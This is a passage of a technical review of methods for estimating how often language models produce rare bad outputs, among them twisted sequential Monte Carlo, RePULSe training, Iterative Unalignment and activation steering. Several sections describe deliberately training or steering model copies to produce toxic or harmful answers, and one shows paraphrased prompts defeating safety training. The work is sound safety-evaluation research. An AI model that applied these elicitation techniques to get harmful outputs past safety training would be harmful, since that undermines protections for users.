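Zhao and colleagues tested all this on small models and short outputs. Their hardest case was the yes/no test for toxic stories, with the classifier's threshold at 99%. The base model, TinyStories, has 33 million parameters and wrote ten tokens after the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a". An exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of draws, which suggests that an output passes the test with a probability of a few in a million. They trained the twists with CTL on approximate samples. For each number of particles, they averaged 20 runs, each with a different exact sample for the upper bound.

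With the base model as the proposal and no resampling, the sampler generally found no toxic stories. Resampling with the learned twists gave tight bounds, but only with many particles. The twist-induced proposal did so with orders of magnitude fewer.

Once the sampler used that proposal, resampling neither helped nor hurt. Zhao and colleagues explain that the proposal already contains the information in the twists. The test supports using learned twists to build a proposal but gives no evidence that the sequential part of the method is needed. Ten tokens may be too few for errors to build up.

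They then compared six ways of learning a proposal on three tasks:

- **Toxicity:** TinyStories writes 20 tokens, and the potential is the classifier's probability that the story is toxic.
- **Sentiment:** GPT-2 Medium continues "I bought this" for ten tokens, and the potential is the probability that a classifier gives the review one star.
- **Infilling:** TinyStories writes 15 tokens to fit a given ten-token ending.

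CTL, soft Q-learning, SIXO and FUDGE learn twists, while PPO and distributional policy gradient (DPG) train a proposal directly. DPG minimises KL(σ‖q), the opposite direction to PPO. The table gives the divergence for single draws from each proposal, without resampling, and lower values are better.

| Method | Toxicity KL(q‖σ) | Toxicity KL(σ‖q) | Sentiment KL(q‖σ) | Sentiment KL(σ‖q) | Infilling KL(q‖σ) | Infilling KL(σ‖q) |
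|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| SIXO | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated log Z as the midpoint of the two bounds with 500 samples. For toxicity and sentiment, they estimated each KL divergence from 2,000 samples of the proposal and 2,000 exact samples of the target. The exact toxic stories took several hours to collect, and the researchers note that in practice one would probably have far fewer exact samples.

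On toxicity, PPO does best on KL(q‖σ) because it minimises that quantity, but both CTL and DPG beat it on KL(σ‖q). This fits the worry that PPO concentrates on some of the toxic stories and neglects others, although a difference of 0.25 is modest. On sentiment, PPO has the worst average in both directions, and its results vary widely between training runs.

DPG performs best on infilling because the task supplies exact samples and DPG makes the best use of them. It takes each prefix from an exact sample and compares the true next token with its own predictions, which it can average exactly over the vocabulary. CTL uses the same exact samples for the first term of its gradient, but approximates the second term by reweighting whole prefixes. It had only four prefixes to reweight per ending, and because Zhao and colleagues held the batch size fixed, it also trained on a quarter as many endings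 per update as the other methods. PPO learns only from its own outputs, which helps explain its KL(σ‖q) of 14.07.

None of the methods samples infilling well. Even DPG's 4.90 means it typically gives a target sample less than a hundredth of the right probability. In one example, the story had to continue with "others and make them feel safe". DPG's text ended with "Mia loved to help", while CTL's ended with "Mia liked to", which does not fit.

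Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may be preferable when exact samples are available and CTL when they are not. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. CTL does clearly better than DPG on sentiment, but on toxicity it scores 1.07 to DPG's 1.12, a difference about as large as the sampling error. In a separate toxicity comparison with fewer training samples, all of them approximate, DPG did much better, with a KL(σ‖q) of 2.48 to CTL's 3.22.

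DPG's scores cannot serve as twists because its training determines only the relative scores of tokens that follow the same prefix. Multiplying all the scores after one prefix by ten leaves the proposal unchanged but gives those texts ten times the weight in resampling. Zhao and colleagues found that resampling with DPG's scores could give worse bounds than not resampling. CTL compares different prefixes of the same length, so its scores can guide both the proposal and resampling.

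The bounds also take the potential as given, so even perfectly tight bounds would not reveal a flaw in it. For one demonstration, Zhao and colleagues raised the classifier's probability to the tenth power and sampled a longer story. They computed no upper bound, saying that exact samples were unavailable for such targets. Rejection sampling could provide them, since the tenth power of a probability is at most 1, but it would be slow. In the sampled story, a girl gets her thumb stuck in her shoe and has to go to the hospital. The classifier rated it 88% likely to be toxic, though few readers would agree. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rating was probably due to words such as "suck" and "hurt".

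## Use since 2024 and comparison with other methods

In the 2024 experiments, learned twists helped mainly by guiding which tokens the sampler drew, and resampling added little. Researchers have since used parts of the method to steer models toward good answers, train them away from bad ones, and estimate how often rare outputs occur.

### Controlled generation

Sampling correct solutions to a mathematics problem that a model rarely solves is the same kind of task as sampling rare misbehavior. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, treat partial solutions as particles and resample between reasoning steps instead of between tokens. Their twist estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in the right answer. They learn it from final answers, without labels for individual steps.

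The sampler cannot use the twist-induced proposal because a reasoning step has far too many possible wordings to score. It instead draws each step directly from the language model and uses the twists only to choose which partial solutions to copy.

The toy example shows how inefficient this can be. Suppose the sampler draws both tokens from the base model and resamples after the first, using the optimal twists. About 91% of the particles then start with B, but only a tenth of those produce "bad". The rest start with A and produce "bad" once in 10,000 tries, and each of these successes has 1,000 times the weight of a success after B. Reaching a 10% relative error takes about 99,000 particles, more than the 91,000 needed for plain counting.

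For this design, the square root of the optimal twist works better, with values of 0.01 for A and 0.316 for B. When an opening succeeds with a small probability v, the standard deviation of its outcome is about √v, so openings that rarely succeed need more tries than their share of the target would give them. With the square root, the same accuracy takes about 22,000 particles, compared with one for the twist-induced proposal with optimal twists.

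*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses explicit checks instead of learned twists. Checks that need little computation, such as whether a token fits a programming language's grammar, shape the proposal, while those that need more, such as running the code written so far, affect only the weights. On tasks that included data science code, SQL database queries and molecule design, small open models with this sampler outperformed models more than eight times their size.

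These applications require less of the sampler than rare-event estimation does. A user who wants one correct proof or one valid query does not need the sampler to find the other correct answers or to estimate Z.

### Training a model away from bad outputs

Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. As training makes bad outputs rarer, the model has fewer of them to learn from. Zhao and colleagues (2025) address this with RePULSe, a training method that uses a second model to keep finding them.

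Its loss has two parts:

loss = −(average reward of the model's own outputs) + α · (average log-probability of outputs from a low-reward target).

The first part is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second, scaled by α, lowers the model's probability of bad outputs. The low-reward target is proportional to p(s)·e^(−β·r(s)), where p is the model in training and r is the reward. Because the target depends on p, it changes as the model learns and still gives most weight to bad outputs that remain relatively likely.

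To sample from this target, they train a proposal q with a modified version of CTL. They train q as a complete language model and define the twist as the ratio of its next-token probability to that of p:

ψ(prefix + x) = q(x | prefix) / p(x | prefix).

Generation then needs one network instead of two. With this definition, the second term of the CTL gradient averages to zero, so CTL and DPG update the model in the same direction on average, though they can differ on a finite batch. If all the samples for a prompt are identical, DPG raises the probability of that text, which can start a feedback loop, while the two terms in CTL cancel and there is no update. DPG did about as well as CTL in the smallest experiment but worse in a larger one.

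These twists, like DPG's scores, cannot be used to guide resampling, so RePULSe draws complete outputs from q and reweights them. This is importance sampling with a proposal trained by CTL, so RePULSe's results provide no evidence about the sequential part of twisted sequential Monte Carlo.

Each RePULSe training step needs one set of samples from p and another from q, which roughly doubles the computation. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the model as the others.

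The smallest experiment with RePULSe used DistilGPT2, the prompt "This man is a" and outputs of at most two tokens. An output counted as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens, mostly swear words. The two-token limit made it possible to calculate the probability of a bad output exactly, using about 50,000 continuations. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first, then barely at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward.

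The larger experiments trained two models on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Reward below which an output is bad | −5 | −7 |
| Test outputs per training run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return (the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model) and the rate of bad outputs. For the smaller model, this was true only where bad outputs were already relatively rare. RePULSe also appeared to make the models harder to attack with optimised prompt suffixes, but that test used only ten prompts.

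The bad outputs in these tests were not extremely rare. For a related measure, Zhao and colleagues set cut-offs at the worst 0.01% of outputs for the smaller model and the worst 0.3% for the larger, so that the reward levels were roughly the same for both. The paper is motivated by failures that happen once in a billion outputs, and a test of 10,000 outputs cannot show whether training has made those rarer.

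RePULSe's advantage also depends on how long training lasts. When the penalty for drifting was weaker and the models were still improving, competing methods given twice as many updates did better. Zhao and colleagues expect more difficulty with models that start out well trained, because q would sample few bad outputs to learn from, as in the cold start problem.

### A twisted sampler that did worse than counting

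Yang and colleagues tested a form of twisted sequential Monte Carlo on ten rare events with probabilities from 10^-9 to 10^-6, each defined as a particular token appearing somewhere in the output. On average, the sampler was 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling. Repeated resampling left it with copies of a few high-scoring prefixes, so the continuations varied little.

This is a poor result, but the sampler differed from the 2024 method in important ways. Instead of using learned twists, it sampled 20 two-token continuations of each prefix and scored the prefix by the target token's average log-probability along them, so the score reflected only the next two tokens. The sampler also appears to have drawn its tokens from the unchanged base model. If so, the rare token still had to appear by chance. In the toy example, even optimal twists do slightly worse than counting when tokens are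 drawn from the base model.

Yang and colleagues left CTL out of their comparison because of the cold start. But their own method used a smooth score for these events, the target token's log-probability, and CTL could in principle have trained on a potential built from the same score. Without that comparison, it is unclear how well learned twists would do on these events.

### Iterative Unalignment

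Iterative Unalignment trains a modified copy of the base model to produce the event, then uses the copy as the proposal in ordinary importance sampling. Training follows the gradient of a surrogate, a smooth score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. For an event defined by a particular token, the surrogate is the copy's log-probability of that token, averaged over positions.

Each of 300 training steps draws 128 outputs from the current copy and adjusts its weights to increase

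surrogate − λ · KL(copy‖base model),

with the KL divergence computed over the whole vocabulary at every position. The penalty keeps the copy from concentrating on a few easy ways of producing the event. Training raises λ when the importance weights become too uneven and lowers it when they are more even than necessary.

This direction of the KL divergence is barely affected by omissions. Yang and colleagues chose it because a batch from the copy provides little information about outputs that the copy rarely produces. They acknowledge that if the surrogate misses some ways of producing the event, the penalty cannot recover them. A surrogate that is too broad wastes samples, while one that is too narrow can leave out part of the probability.

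The comparison is based on how many samples each method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, Iterative Unalignment needed about 350 samples and plain sampling about 87 million. With training included, the gain over plain sampling was about 1,750-fold for ten-token outputs and about 950-fold for 50-token outputs. On the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,400 samples, compared with about 135 million for plain sampling.

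Events with several parts were harder. One event required three given tokens in any order and had a probability of 3.7 in a million. The method reduced the number of samples needed for it 196-fold, but the gain was 11-fold with training included. For a similar event with a probability of 0.7%, training raised the method's total computation to about 146 times that of plain sampling.

Yang and colleagues could check such small probabilities because token events allow a shortcut. One can add up the probability that the model gives the token at each position until it first appears, so even outputs without the token contribute to the estimate. About a million outputs were enough to estimate a probability near 4·10^-9 to within 1%. Iterative Unalignment is therefore unnecessary for events like these. Its value depends on events without a shortcut, and there is much less evidence for extremely rare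 events of that kind.

### Steered models and Markov chains

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also build an unsafe version of the model, but without training. They compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, then add a multiple of it to the activations while the model generates text. To keep the importance weights stable, they can blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose these settings on a tenth of the queries and use them for the rest.

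Five safety-trained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, were tested on 313 harmful requests. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10^-4. Reported estimates go as low as 5·10^-12, but 10,000 plain samples cannot confirm values that small.

The same work shows that even a very precise estimate for one wording of a prompt may be badly misleading about the risk in use, because it may reveal little about similar prompts. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated probability of about one in ten million of answering one request harmfully, but the estimate was 28% for one of 25 ordinary paraphrases of that request.

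Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly makes random changes to one output, and do not build a proposal model. Each step cuts the current text at a random point, has the language model generate a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours high rewards. In the long run, the chain samples from an exponentiated-reward target like the one in twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues run chains at several reward strengths and combine them to recover the original distribution.

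They estimated how often a story model with 8 million parameters writes 100-token continuations that are very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each approach, the chains reached probability densities orders of magnitude below those plain sampling could measure. Some of the unreadable stories repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, yet the model gave them a high probability.

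Yang and colleagues ran this method on five of their token events. Its estimates were good for the event with probability 6·10^-4 and roughly right for the one at 10^-5, but it found no cases of the three rarer events, the most common of which had a probability of 1.8·10^-6. The chains had 1.38 times the computing budget of Iterative Unalignment. However, Yang and colleagues had developed a competing method, and they used the same settings for every event, so tuning might have helped.

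### When the input is random

Other work estimates how often a randomly chosen input triggers a bad output. Wu and Hilton (2025) study a model that always picks its most probable next token, and estimate the probability that a random input makes it pick a given token. Because only the input is random, this probability complements the one that twisted sequential Monte Carlo estimates, which is over sampled outputs.

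Some of their estimators search for triggering inputs and correct for the search with importance weights. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that these estimators often find no such input for the rarest tokens and return zero. Another estimator, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each of the model's final activations into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, turning n activations into n² artificial ones. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be, and it tends to overestimate rare probabilities.

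Parulekar and Liu's alternative resembles sequential Monte Carlo. It starts with a population of activations, discards those that score below a threshold for the target token, copies the rest, perturbs the copies and repeats with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. Its accuracy depends on a fitted approximation to the distribution of real activations.

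They tested it on transformers with one, two and four layers. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of the models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it mostly overestimated. Safety auditors might reasonably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

### Choosing a method

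| Method | What is random | What it needs | Rarity tested | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo with CTL | Outputs for a fixed prompt | Event-positive samples or a smooth potential | A few in a million | No comparison that includes training cost |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Outputs for a fixed prompt | Model weights and a surrogate that covers the whole event | About 10^-9 | About 950 to 1,750 times on GPT-2 Small at 10^-8 to 10^-7, training included |
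| Steered proposals (Angell and colleagues) | Outputs for a fixed prompt | Model weights, contrasting examples and some event hits for tuning | About 10^-4 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Markov chain sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Outputs for a fixed prompt | A smooth score; no access to weights | About 10^-5 on token events | Smaller relative errors in the tails for the same number of tokens |
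| Input search (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs | Exact probabilities of inputs | 10^-5 to 10^-9, often returning zero | Not comparable |
| Activation methods (Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu) | Inputs | Access to internal activations | 10^-5 to 10^-9 | Not comparable |

Plain sampling is often best for events more common than about one in 10,000, since training a proposal can take more compute than it saves. Steering is useful when there are hundreds of prompts to test, because the same settings can be used for all of them. Markov chains suit people who can query a model without access to its weights.

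For much rarer events, Iterative Unalignment is the best-supported method when someone can write a surrogate that covers every way the event can happen. That is easy when the event is the output of a particular token, but hard when it is an agent deleting a database. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command, as the surrogate, but they support this with a preliminary test on token events.

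Twisted sequential Monte Carlo is most useful when the samples matter as much as the probability, and when a smooth potential can guide the learning. Its training objective penalises missing parts of the target distribution, which helps when searching for different kinds of failure. The method can also resample partway through a text, though there is still little evidence that this helps. The two-sided bounds are a weaker reason to choose it, because they work for any proposal whose probabilities one can compute, including an unaligned copy of the model.

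Any method that samples bad outputs efficiently can also help someone who wants those outputs. Zhao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their proposal is in some sense "explicitly trained to be harmful", and that a capable one could do significant damage if someone released, stole or leaked it. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward reversed achieves something similar, so their method generally creates no new capability. This is a reasonable argument for publishing the method, but a developer that trains such a proposal from a capable model still has to keep it secure.
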